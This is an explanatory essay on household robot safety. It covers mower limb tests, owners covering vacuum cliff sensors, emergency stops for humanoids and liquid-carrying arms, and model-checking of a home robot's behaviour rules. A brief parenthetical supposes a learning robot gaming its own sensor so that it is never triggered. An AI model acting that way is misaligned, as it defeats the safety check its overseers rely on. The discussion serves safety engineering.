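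By 2022, mowers did better in tests with a model of a child's foot. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) reports that none of the models tested that year injured the foot. But almost all of them cut a wooden stick, 4 cm thick and 55 cm long, that stood in for a child's arm. The one exception, the Einhell Freelexo, was only "satisfactory" at mowing.

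Part of the explanation may be that makers had fixed only what the new standard tested, but the press reports aren't enough to confirm this. The models changed between the tests, and the deadline for withdrawing older, conflicting national standards was not until September 2022.

In the 2024 test, Jungfer reports, seven of the eight mowers passed the European standard, but under Stiftung Warentest's stricter tests they earned no better than "sufficient" for safety, one grade above "poor". Even that was lenient, since a safety failure would normally have earned a "poor". Jungfer doesn't list which model failed with which limb. Newer navigation hasn't removed the problem. *Robot mower tested* (2025), from the German magazine selbst ist der Mann, compared eight mowers that steer by satellite, camera or laser, and one failed because of safety issues.

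Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard of this kind, the law presumes that a complying product meets the corresponding safety requirements. CENELEC's amendment is meant to support such a citation. But according to the introduction to IEC's consolidated mower standard, a mower that complies with the text does not necessarily comply with the standard's safety principles if an examination finds other features that make it less safe. A bumper that an arm can slide under seems a fair example.

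Stiftung Warentest's limbs are also stand-ins. A wooden stick doesn't bend or pull away, so cutting one in a laboratory doesn't show how often mowers injure people in gardens. The accident reports suggest that such injuries are rare but serious. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*, the Austrian safety organisation KFV warns that mowers don't always detect small or flat obstacles. In media reports, KFV found the cases of an eleven-month-old boy who needed foot surgery in 2024 and a three-month-old whose hand was injured in 2025. Babies can't crawl at three months, so the younger child was probably lying on the ground, a posture that neither the standing nor the kneeling probe represents. Media reports can't establish an injury rate, because they miss cases and don't record how many mowers ran near children without incident.

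Studies of hedgehogs suggest that the animal's size is a large part of the difficulty. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robotic mowers with hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions, and used a separate damage category for cases where the mower didn't detect a juvenile. Encounters ranged from harmless to fatal, depending on the model. Some mowers have pivoting blades, which fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. This helps when the sensors have failed, because the blades don't need a signal from them to fold.

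A mower that meets the standard has passed tests with a particular set of probes. That makes it safer than one that failed, but parents still have good reason to keep it off the lawn while a baby is there.

### How false stops lead owners to cover sensors

Vacuum owners have described how false stops lead them to disable sensors. In *E4 problems with area rugs*, a thread on Roborock's forum, the owner of a new E4 vacuum says it drives in circles when placed on a rug with a lot of black in its pattern. The owner asks for a setting to switch off cliff sensing and offers to accept the blame if the robot falls down the stairs. Until that setting exists, the owner plans to cover the sensors, "like everyone else does".

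A reply, evidently from Roborock's staff, promised to pass the request to the developers and accepted covering the sensors as a workaround. In December 2020 a support employee made the same promise to another owner in the thread. Two years later an owner of two other Roborock models asked whether the company would ever fix the problem.

Other owners have suggested fixes for makers to adopt. In *Option to turn off cliff sensors*, also on a Roborock forum, one owner proposes a code or a signed waiver in case the lawyers are worried, and another wants an exception for a rug marked on the map. An owner with robots on three floors says only one of the robots needs cliff sensors. *Vacuum cliff sensor bypass*, on Wyze's forum, begins with an owner whose Wyze and Roomba vacuums both avoid a black-bordered rug. The owner wants to mark it as a "safe zone". Another owner had already physically damaged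 an old Roomba's cliff sensors because of a dark floor and heater grates.

Some of these robots can detect tampering. A Roborock owner who covered a sensor got an error message, and a Wyze vacuum would not start until its owner covered the sensors a different way. Such checks catch clumsy attempts but leave the rug uncleaned, so the owner still has a reason to try again.

The posts are good evidence that people defeat a safeguard to get an ordinary chore done, and that at least one maker's staff went along with it. They don't show how often this happens, because owners with pale carpets have little reason to write to forums about cliff sensors. They also don't report what happened to the robots with covered sensors later, when someone carried them upstairs or sold them.

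Even so, the motive changes the arithmetic of the threshold. Imagine a very sensitive sensor that catches 99 percent of hazards but stops for nothing so often that one owner in ten disables it. Averaged over all owners, it catches about 89 percent. A less sensitive one that catches 95 percent, and that only one owner in a hundred disables, catches about 94 percent. The sensor that performs worse in the laboratory protects more people. This assumes that those who disable the sensor face the same hazards as everyone else. Several of the forum owners say they have no stairs near the robot, and if that is typical, the loss is smaller. (Owners aren't the only ones who can find a way around a sensor, since a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid triggering it.)

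### What factories know about defeated guards

Industrial safety specialists have studied this problem for much longer. In a survey published in 2006, the German accident insurers' federation estimated that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. The estimate relied on the judgement of safety practitioners, and it can't be applied to homes. Vacuum owners aren't under pressure to produce more parts per hour, as machine operators may be, but they also get no training and nobody inspects their robots.

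Workers mostly defeat guards because the guards make a task slower, more awkward or impossible, and that explanation does carry over to consumer robots. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, accounts for this in the design process. Designers list every task people do with the machine, including setting up, cleaning and clearing jams. For each task, they ask whether a person can do it with the interlock working, and what the person would gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view or less effort. The standard doesn't cover cliff sensors, but the same method could easily be applied to them.

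Applied to a cliff sensor, the assessment might look like this:

| Task | Possible with the sensor working? | Gain from defeating it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a pale floor downstairs | Yes | None | None |
| Clean a black rug downstairs | No | A clean rug | Strong |
| Clean a pale landing above the stairs | Yes | None | None |
| Clean a black rug on that landing | No | A clean rug | Strong |

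A black rug gives owners a reason to cover a robot vacuum's cliff sensors, because the sensors can mistake it for a drop and stop the robot. If the rug is on a landing, covering the sensors also means the robot can fall down the stairs. An engineer could have worked this out before Roborock or Wyze sold any vacuums, so covering a cliff sensor counts as foreseeable misuse.

Under ISO 14119, designers first remove or reduce any incentive to defeat an interlock, for example by providing a special operating mode for the awkward task. If some incentive remains, they make defeat harder by placing switches out of reach, using parts that can't be removed with ordinary tools, or checking that signals are plausible. The order matters because obstruction alone can lead owners to damage sensors, as the Roomba owner did, and a damaged sensor is harder to restore than a covered one.

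### An off switch, an exempt area or a better sensor

Many owners ask for a switch that turns off cliff sensing, and this is better than covering the sensor. The robot can record that cliff sensing is off, remind the owner and turn it back on at the next run, none of which works reliably with a covered sensor. In a flat without stairs, the owner loses almost no protection. But the switch applies to the whole home even when only one rug causes the false stops, and a setting that made sense downstairs becomes dangerous when someone carries the robot upstairs. Makers could reduce this risk by tying the setting to a single floor's map and letting it expire.

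The waiver that one owner suggested would address the maker's liability but not the hazard. That might be enough if only the robot were at risk, but a falling vacuum could also hit someone who never signed the waiver, such as a toddler at the bottom of the stairs. A 4 kg vacuum that falls down a 2.7 m staircase releases about 106 joules, more than three times the kinetic energy of NEO at walking pace, although most of that goes into the steps.

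A more targeted fix is to let the owner mark the rug on the map as an exempt area, so that the robot ignores its cliff sensors only there. This satisfies the Wyze owner's request and keeps the protection at the stairs, but that protection now depends on the map. If the robot's position estimate is off by 30 cm, the exempt area shifts by 30 cm, so a rug that ends 20 cm from the top step is a poor candidate. The exempt area can also be in the wrong place because the family has moved the rug or the robot has loaded the wrong floor's map. A sensible design would block exemptions near known drops, slow the robot down inside the exempt area and cancel the exemption whenever the robot's position is uncertain.

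A better sensor removes the reason for the exemption. It can measure how long light takes to return, or the angle at which it arrives, and calculate the distance to the floor, which indicates a drop much more directly than brightness does. Very dark surfaces can still return too little light for a reliable measurement, and a heater grate may still register as a drop even though the robot could cross it. These sensors also add cost and don't help the vacuums already in people's homes. For new models, though, they are the strongest option, since an owner whose robot cleans the black rug has no reason to cover its sensors. For existing vacuums, an exempt area added by software update is probably the best available compromise, provided the robot's positioning is good enough.

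The case for letting owners disable a sensor is weaker when the robot can hurt people more seriously. Someone who switches off a vacuum's cliff sensor usually owns the thing most likely to break, but with a mower, or a humanoid carrying hot tea, the owner gets the convenience while a child bears most of the risk. A humanoid that stops for every coat on a chair will give its owner as strong a motive to disable person detection as a black rug gives a vacuum owner to disable the cliff sensor. Makers can't reasonably offer an off switch for person detection, so they have to make it good enough that people will leave it on, or have the robot slow down when it is unsure and stop only when it is more certain.

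## When stopping is not safe

Detecting a child in time helps only if the robot then responds safely. Whether stopping is safe depends on how the robot stops and what it is holding.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but keeps the power on, so the motors can hold their position.

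| Stop | Vacuum cleaner | Arm on a fixed or wide base | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | Rolls to a halt within centimetres | Sags or drops unless brakes catch it | Falls |
| Brake, then cut power | Works, but gains little | Stops smoothly, then needs brakes to hold it | Falls when the power goes, unless it has sat or knelt first |
| Brake, keep power on | Useful for a short pause | Keeps its grip and can resume | Stays up as long as its balance control works |

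A vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second rolls only 4.5 cm if friction slows it at 1 metre per second squared, so cutting the power is nearly always enough. A mower is more complicated because its blades keep spinning after its wheels have stopped. Electric braking stops the blades sooner than letting them run down, but it depends on working electronics.

Industrial arms usually have brakes that a spring closes when the power fails, so they stay in place. A light home arm without such brakes sags under gravity, whether or not it is holding something. If its gripper opens when the power fails, it drops the mug it was carrying, but a gripper that locks shut to hold the mug would also hold a trapped finger.

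Keeping the power on avoids these problems but relies on the same motors and electronics that may have caused the emergency. That is a good reason for the rule in IEC 60204-1 that an emergency stop must end with the power off. A standing humanoid can meet that rule safely only by getting down before the power goes off.

### Why a balancing robot falls

A standing humanoid, like a person, constantly makes small corrections to keep its balance. Without them it falls, even with its joints locked. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a research project at the German university RPTU, describes a humanoid with braked joints as a "standing pendulum" that falls uncontrollably.

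*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. With its joints locked, a robot of this size falls roughly like a uniform rod pivoting at the feet. If it starts with a lean of 1 degree, it takes about a second to reach 10 degrees and another three quarters of a second to hit the floor. Its head lands at √(3gL), or about 6.9 metres per second, where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the robot's height. The fall releases about 530 joules. A robot of the same height with NEO's 30 kg mass would release 240 joules, roughly eight times NEO's kinetic energy at walking pace.

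When a robot's joints go limp, it folds at the knees and hips, so it lands closer to its feet. It still falls on whatever is there, and Prather and Keller warn that it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

At a 2025 trade show, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button, according to Tech Briefs (2025).

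### Getting down under control

The simplest improvement on a free fall is active damping. Each motor resists its joint's movement, more strongly the faster the joint moves, as a door closer slows a door. The legs then fold slowly. But damping acts only on the joints, so it won't stop a robot that is already toppling over.

Kneeling is a more orderly way to stop, because the robot gives up much of its height under control and has less far to fall when the power is cut. The idea is old. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) cites a 2004 paper on landing a human-size robot on its knees as it falls forward. Sprout already has a learned policy for kneeling, which could serve the same purpose.

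Both methods take time that a running robot may not have. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standing stop. They also trained one network to estimate the chance that the stop will succeed and another to estimate the danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few moments. Otherwise it switches to damping and goes down.

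The researchers simulated 179,650 stops, each starting from a body position recorded from human movement, and the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4 percent of them. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit for recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. If NEO has a similar limit, it would fall if it stopped suddenly from its listed top running speed of 6.2 metres per second.

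The check is strict. Of the stops it approved, 99.78 percent ended with the robot standing, and it approved only 3.89 percent of the stops that were going to fail. If both rates come from the same trials, they also imply that it rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of those rejections is a kind of false stop, because the robot goes down unnecessarily. That may be acceptable when the aim is to protect a robot in an empty laboratory, but in a living room it depends on who is standing next to the robot. The networks receive no map of the surroundings, so their output can't depend on whether a child is nearby.

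*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a similar estimate earlier, during normal work. It triggers the stop when the robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely. This suits a home better, because the robot does not have to wait for someone to press a button, by which time stopping may be unsafe.

When a fall is certain, the robot can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that takes over only at that point and moves the robot to reduce damage. It worked on a real Unitree G1, but it can't deal adequately with stairs and ledges, which many homes have. The policy is also designed to protect the robot's components, so a landing that protects an expensive head could still injure a child. Long and colleagues cite a warning time of more than 400 milliseconds for SafeFall's fall predictor.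 *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, mentions another predictor that gives more than a second of warning. A second might be enough for an alert adult to step aside, but probably not for a toddler.

A wide wheeled base avoids most of this because the robot stays upright with its motors off. A robot that balances on two wheels falls when it loses power, as a legged robot does. A wide base can't climb stairs, and it can still tip if the robot brakes hard or reaches too far, but it seems the better choice for a home with small children where the robot doesn't need to climb stairs.

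### A standard for factories

ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids.

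In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), and national bodies had yet to vote on a further draft. Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that the target for publication was May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. By then companies will have been offering home humanoids for over two years. Their makers could borrow the standard's tests, but a family can't keep toddlers out of the space where a robot might fall, as a factory can.

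### How far a robot travels with a full cup

Even a robot that stays upright needs room to stop. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a steady deceleration a, it covers

d = vt + v² / (2a)

The robot, moving at 1 metre per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, travels 0.3 m before it begins to brake. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 0.25 m, for a total of 0.55 m. If the robot is carrying a full cup, it may be able to brake at only half that rate, which doubles the braking distance to 0.5 m and raises the total to 0.8 m.

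| Speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² (full cup) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.28 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.91 m | 1.40 m |

The deceleration limit for the cup depends on how far the liquid tilts. Under steady braking, the surface settles at an angle whose tangent is a/g. In a cup 80 mm wide, that raises the liquid at the wall by about 4 mm at 1 m/s² and 8 mm at 2 m/s². If the braking starts suddenly, the liquid overshoots and can rise roughly twice as far, so a drink poured to 1 cm below the rim stays in at 1 m/s² but spills at 2 m/s².

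A robot can make up for the longer stopping distance by walking more slowly. With the full cup, it stops within the original 0.55 m if it walks at 0.79 metres per second instead of 1. But it has to slow down before it meets the child, so it must register from the start that the cup is full.

Braking can also be cleverer. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, the first version of their paper on the laboratory arm, treat the water as a pendulum that swings when the cup accelerates. Their controller works out a complete stop 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead, so it has a plan ready whenever an alarm comes. They tested it on a movement of about half a metre per second and set a limit of 5 degrees of tilt. Without a model of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With the model, the arm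 took 0.87 seconds and the tilt reached 5.3 degrees. (The slightly different figures given earlier come from the revised version.)

An extra 0.14 seconds is worth it to keep hot tea in the cup, but the method requires knowing the cup's shape. The length of the imaginary pendulum depends mostly on the cup's width. When the researchers deliberately made it 50 percent too long, as if the cup were wider than it was, the tilt rose to 8.1 degrees. Ordinary mugs have less regular shapes than the plain cylinder the researchers used. The controller also assumes that the arm may move in any direction while it stops, which isn't true when a child is on one side.

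### Stopping halfway through a task

Robots also have to stop when an owner changes their mind, or when the robot's software detects partway through that a task breaks a rule. Tsai and colleagues point out that refusing a task does not control a motion already underway. A robot that abandons a delivery while holding a full container still has to steady the container or put it down. They argue that evaluators should treat "safe noncompletion" as a separate result from unsafe failure and needless refusal.

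Training a robot to refuse a task may not make it stop once the task has begun. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that controls an arm. The researchers used several existing methods to train the model not to do particular tasks, such as turning on a stove. They then let the original model begin the task and handed control to the retrained model partway through.

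One of these methods teaches the arm to return to its home position instead of doing the forbidden task. The retrained model never turned on the stove from a fresh start, but it turned it on in 97.5 percent of runs after an early handover and in every run after a handover halfway through. When the forbidden task was to place a bottle on a rack, the same method prevented the placement, but 65 percent of the halfway handovers led to a physical incident such as a dropped bottle. A test that checked only whether the arm completed the forbidden task would have recorded those runs as successes.

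The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces the movement at each moment with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model trains on these altered recordings and on unaltered recordings of permitted tasks, so it learns to freeze during the forbidden task and carry out the permitted ones as usual.

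After a handover, they measured how often the arm finished the forbidden task, how often something dropped or fell over, and how often the commands hit the controller's limits. With SAFI, the arm finished the forbidden task in 1.3 percent of runs, down from 99.7 percent for the original model, and nothing dropped or fell. In separate tests of permitted tasks, the arm still succeeded in 93 to 97 percent of attempts.

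When the altered training recordings covered only the time before the gripper first closed, the arm refused from a fresh start but finished the forbidden task after almost every handover. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task reduced this to 0.6 percent. Learning to refuse at the start apparently does not teach a robot what to do when it is already holding a bottle.

SAFI also did worse than its average on one task, which was to move a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. The arm still finished this task after 27.5 percent of the halfway handovers. In a longer test, the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of only 32.5 percent of runs, compared with 72.5 percent at half the time. A robot that stops while holding something has to stay powered and keep a good grip for as long as the stop lasts.

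All of this took place in simulation, with one training run per model. Liu and colleagues also chose only tasks in which a simple scripted hold prevented both completion and accidents. They did not include tasks in which a robot should put an object down or withdraw from contact, which they leave for later work.

### After the owner adds a load, a tool or a task

An added load can make a robot tip over while stopping, even if its safe state, standing still, remains stable. Suppose a 40 kg robot on wheels has its centre of mass 60 cm above the floor and its front wheels 25 cm ahead of that point. It tips forward if it brakes harder than 4.1 metres per second squared. The owner hangs a 5 kg shopping bag on its outstretched hand, 1 m above the floor and 70 cm ahead of the robot's centre of mass. The robot is still stable with its motors off, but its braking limit drops to 2.6 metres per second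 squared. If the maker set the emergency stop to brake at 3, the robot will now tip over towards the person it was trying to avoid hitting.

Legged robots face the same problem with less margin for error. The two networks that Long and colleagues use to approve a stop receive no data from the arm joints, because excluding it made them better at recognising failures in unfamiliar movements. A heavy bag can therefore affect their estimates only by changing how the rest of the body moves. The stop that Sun and colleagues use ends with the robot standing with both arms raised beside its body, which is much less sensible if it is carrying a tray of drinks than if its hands are empty.

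A maker could have the robot estimate an object's weight from the force on its arm as it begins to lift, and recalculate how fast it may walk and how hard it may brake. If the robot could not stop safely while carrying the object, it should put it back while it is only a few centimetres above the table.

The safe state depends on what the robot is holding. Cutting the power may be acceptable when it is holding a sponge, but with a kitchen knife, it may drop the knife. If the robot kneels instead, it could bring the blade down to a toddler's height. Holding still is better if the blade points away from people, but a child can still walk into it.

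A stop that works on the robot's own body can still fail when the task changes. The safety monitor from Sun and colleagues applies to one known task and environment. Long and colleagues aim for a stop that works across tasks. Their version trained on walking transferred well to imitated human movements, with falls in 1.31 percent of trials. When the version trained on imitated movements had to stop a walking robot, the robot fell in 7.99 percent of trials.

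Stopping can be the wrong response when a robot is ironing. If the robot freezes with the iron face down, the iron burns the shirt and may start a fire. If the robot cuts its own power, the iron stays hot. To make the iron safe, the robot has to put it on its stand and unplug it, which takes several seconds of ordinary movement, possibly with a child nearby. An owner who teaches a robot to iron should therefore also have to teach it to put the iron away when interrupted, with examples from every stage of the job.

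## Written behaviour rules, and what happens when an owner adds one

An owner who teaches a robot to put the iron away when someone interrupts it is adding a behaviour rule to the ones the robot already follows. How the robot chooses between these rules determines whether the new one runs and whether the older ones still do.

The most thoroughly analysed home example is the Care-O-bot, a one-armed robot butler with a tray, developed by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in its Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house used for experiments. Nobody lives there permanently, and more than 50 sensors detect things like an open fridge door or a person on the sofa. Much of this work is over ten years old, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still uses the Care-O-bot as its domestic case study.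 Newer robots may use an AI model to interpret rules given in ordinary language, which adds other difficulties, but they still need a way to decide which rule takes priority.

### How the Care-O-bot chooses what to do

Each Care-O-bot rule consists of conditions and a list of actions. *The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) gives the rule for the fridge warning in full. It applies when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the user. The robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says "The fridge door is open!" It then cancels any plans to go elsewhere, offers the user a choice between sending it to the kitchen and having it wait, and records that it has told the user.

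The robot has 31 rules by default and can run only one at a time. If the conditions of several rules hold, it picks the one with the highest priority, a number from 0 to 90. Each rule is also marked as interruptible or uninterruptible. The robot abandons an interruptible rule as soon as the conditions of a higher-priority rule hold, but it always finishes an uninterruptible one.

| Rule | Priority | Can other rules interrupt it? |
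|---|---|---|
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | No |
| Warn about the fridge | 60 | No |
| Remind the user about the 5 p.m. medicine | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen on request | 40 | Yes |
| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |

With these settings, an open fridge can interrupt a medicine reminder. The reminder restarts after the fridge warning only if its conditions still hold. This order may be reasonable, since the warning is short and medicine can usually wait a minute, but nobody could work it out from the medicine rule alone.

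### Stating a requirement and checking it

Before anyone can check a set of rules, they have to state exactly what the robot should do. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with a few extra symbols for time, such as □ for "always" and ♦ for "now or at some later time". Take the requirement "if the fridge door stays open, the robot eventually tells the person". In symbols, it becomes:

□(open → ♦(told ∨ ¬open))

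The arrow means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula requires that whenever the door is open, eventually the robot tells the person or the door is shut. It sets no deadline, so a robot that tells the person about the open fridge three days later still satisfies it.

A model checker is a program that tests such a formula against a model of the robot. The model contains every state that the rules and sensor readings can lead to, and the checker examines every path through those states. If a path breaks the requirement, the checker can output it as a counterexample. Trials in the house cover only the situations that occur during them, whereas a model checker also covers rare coincidences, such as the doorbell ringing just as the fridge has been open for 30 seconds.

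Dixon and colleagues translated the 31 rules by hand into a model for a checker called NuSMV. The model had 130,593 reachable states. They tested seven requirements, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot hasn't told the user, it goes to the living room and says so | Fails | A higher-priority rule, such as the doorbell rule, can run instead |
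| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge rule | Holds | No other rule can interrupt it |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it gets there | Fails | Other rules can run first or interrupt |
| The same, if the robot selects the kitchen rule | Fails | Other rules can interrupt |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot has had no plan to watch for an hour, it comes and suggests watching | Fails | Other rules can run first or interrupt |
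| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot records this | Holds | No other rule can interrupt it |
| The fridge rule interrupts a trip to the kitchen at once, unless the tray is moving | Holds | It has a higher priority |

The researchers expected all four failures, which don't necessarily mean the robot is faulty. Most people would want it to answer the door before mentioning the fridge. The general fridge requirement is also too strict, because it requires a warning even if someone shuts the fridge while the robot is answering the door. The formula above allows for that case, but it would still fail if the doorbell rang forever, which is possible in the model because any sensor can change at any time.

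### A proof about a model

An earlier model of the same 31 rules produced the opposite result on two of these points. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, then used another program to translate the model for the model checker SPIN. All four requirements they tested held, including that the robot goes to the kitchen when told to and comes to the sofa to suggest television.

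The two models make different assumptions about the house. In the earlier one, the doorbell never rings and the person is either idle or doing one of five activities. Only one rule can apply at any moment, so the researchers could leave out priorities and interruptions. Dixon and colleagues included both and let the sensor readings change freely. The earlier proof is valid, but most homes have more going on than its model allows.

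A proof's usefulness also depends on how well the formula captures what people want. Webster and colleagues started with the requirement that the robot remind the person to take their medicine. The formula they proved requires only that the robot registers at 5 p.m. that the medicine is due, which it could do without saying anything. Similarly, none of the fridge rule's conditions checks whether anyone is in the living room, so a proof that the robot says the sentence doesn't show that anyone hears it. A model checker can't find these gaps because it compares the rules with the formula, not with what people meant by it.

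The model also simplifies the robot. Dixon and colleagues left out timing details of a minute or less, including the fridge rule's 30 seconds, and represented the hour without television in steps of 15 minutes. In their model, the robot always reaches the living room and a fridge sensor is never stuck on "closed". Translating the rules into the model can also introduce errors. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues (2017) automated the translation in *CRutoN* with a tool that reads the robot's rules directly. But Dixon acknowledged in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* that nobody had formally proved that either the hand translation or the tool was correct.

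### A helpful rule that silences the fridge warning

Suppose an owner with weak hands wants help carrying food. She adds a rule that whenever the fridge door is open, the robot should come to the kitchen and hold out its tray until the door closes. She gives the rule a priority of 85 so that it comes before the doorbell, and makes it uninterruptible so that the robot doesn't drive off while she is putting a dish on the tray. Each choice is sensible, but if she leaves the fridge door ajar one evening, the rule will keep the robot in the kitchen, holding out its tray, until someone closes the door.

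| Time | What happens in the kitchen | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | She opens the fridge | Starts the tray rule |
| 20 seconds | She leaves with the door ajar | Keeps holding out the tray |
| Just after 30 seconds | The conditions for the fridge warning now hold | Keeps holding out the tray |
| 8 hours | Someone shuts the door | Ends the tray rule, but no longer has a reason to give the warning |

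The robot stays beside an open fridge all night without warning anyone. This will happen every time, because the tray rule applies whenever the warning rule does and overrides it.

Changing only one of her two settings doesn't restore the warning. If she makes the tray rule interruptible but keeps its priority at 85, the warning can't interrupt it because the warning's priority is only 60. If she lowers the rule's priority to 50 but keeps it uninterruptible, the rule normally starts 30 seconds before the warning can and blocks the warning. Changing both settings restores the warning, but the robot may then leave while she is still loading the tray. A better fix is to make the tray rule apply only while someone is in the kitchen, so that it ends when she walks out.

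Repeating the two fridge checks from the table wouldn't reveal the problem. The general requirement already failed because of the doorbell, and it still fails. The requirement about what happens "once the robot has selected the fridge rule" still holds, but only because the robot never selects that rule. A model checker can find the problem by testing whether the robot still gives the warning on any path. The formula to test is □¬told, "the robot never tells the person", which should fail before the owner's change and holds afterwards.

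A missed fridge warning may cost the owner some food, but the same kind of conflict could silence a warning about a gas hob.

### Forbidding an action or forbidding a state

Owners can also teach a robot new actions, and a rule that names the forbidden actions won't cover ones added later. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) describe this problem in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, using the example of a factory robot that carries workpieces on a small conveyor belt. The belt must not run while the robot is in the corridor or at its charger, because a workpiece could fall off.

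A reaction rule can prevent this by requiring or forbidding a named action in a given situation. For example, it can forbid the robot to start receiving or delivering a workpiece while in the corridor. Engineers have to revise this rule whenever they add another action that could start the belt. They also need more rules to keep the robot from driving into the corridor with the belt already running.

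A state rule specifies a condition that must hold, however the robot achieves it. Here, the belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planning program, Tumato, excludes any action that could break the rule. It checks each action's intended outcome and any unintended outcomes the engineers have listed, such as a workpiece getting stuck while the belt keeps running.

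"Do not pour tea while a child is in the kitchen" is a reaction rule. If the owner teaches the robot to serve soup, the rule doesn't cover that, although soup can scald a child just as badly. "Keep open containers of hot liquid at least a metre from any child" is a state rule, and it covers both tea and soup.

State rules still need some upkeep. The planner can classify serving soup as dangerous only if someone has recorded that this action puts hot liquid on the tray. If an owner leaves that out, the rule won't apply to soup, even though the owner hasn't changed the rule itself. The robot also needs a monitoring program to convert sensor readings into the simple categories that the planner uses, such as "child near" or "no child near". If that program misses a crawling child, both kinds of rule fail.

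A child can also walk up to a robot that is already carrying soup. Tumato can restore safety only if a single action is enough, such as stopping the belt. If some state has no such action, Tumato reports this during planning and produces no plan. A robot with soup might well need several actions, such as backing away, turning and putting the bowl down.

Strict state rules can also leave a robot with no permitted action. Vermaelen and Holvoet show this on a five-by-five grid whose outer squares are unsafe. Because the robot may drift sideways as it moves, it has no safe move from many of the squares. A robot that must stay a metre away from children could get stuck in the same way in a narrow kitchen.

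Planning is fast when the model is small. Tumato took 2 to 3 seconds on a modest dual-core processor with 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds with 2,688 states and 18 actions. An owner could probably accept that delay after teaching the robot a new action, but a real home would need many more states.

### What people find hard about programming a robot

*A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) reviews 45 papers on systems that let non-experts program robots. It notes that software written by non-professionals tends to contain many errors, and that novices often care more about ease than robustness. That evidence comes from ordinary software, so it doesn't establish an error rate for household robots.

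In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to program a home robot on a tablet to do tasks such as putting away a toy or fetching groceries from the garage. No physical robot was present. Participants spoke a command and drew a route on a floor plan, and the software filled in the missing steps. If a participant said to put the groceries in the kitchen, for example, the software added steps for picking them up and then placing them in a cabinet.

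Twelve participants found this way of giving instructions unintuitive, and eleven wanted to enter the program step by step. Participants relied heavily on the finished list of steps to find mistakes, and six wanted to redo or revise their program after reading it. Eleven liked the automatic assumptions, while thirteen felt the assumptions took away some of their control, and a few said both.

Two participants wanted to keep the robot out of a particular area. The software couldn't do this, because it reduces a drawn route to general regions such as "kitchen" or "living room". If a parent drew a line around a baby's play mat, the robot would receive only an instruction to go to the living room.

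Four participants thought they were responsible for keeping the house as the robot's program required, for instance by making sure a container was in the right place. This is hard in a shared home, where a visitor may move the container without knowing that a program depends on it.

The participants were 25 years old on average, and over half had programmed before, so other owners might struggle more. The list of steps that helped them so much shows only one program at a time. The tray rule would look correct on such a list, because an owner would have to compare it with the fridge rule to see the mistake.

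### Checking an owner's rule before it runs

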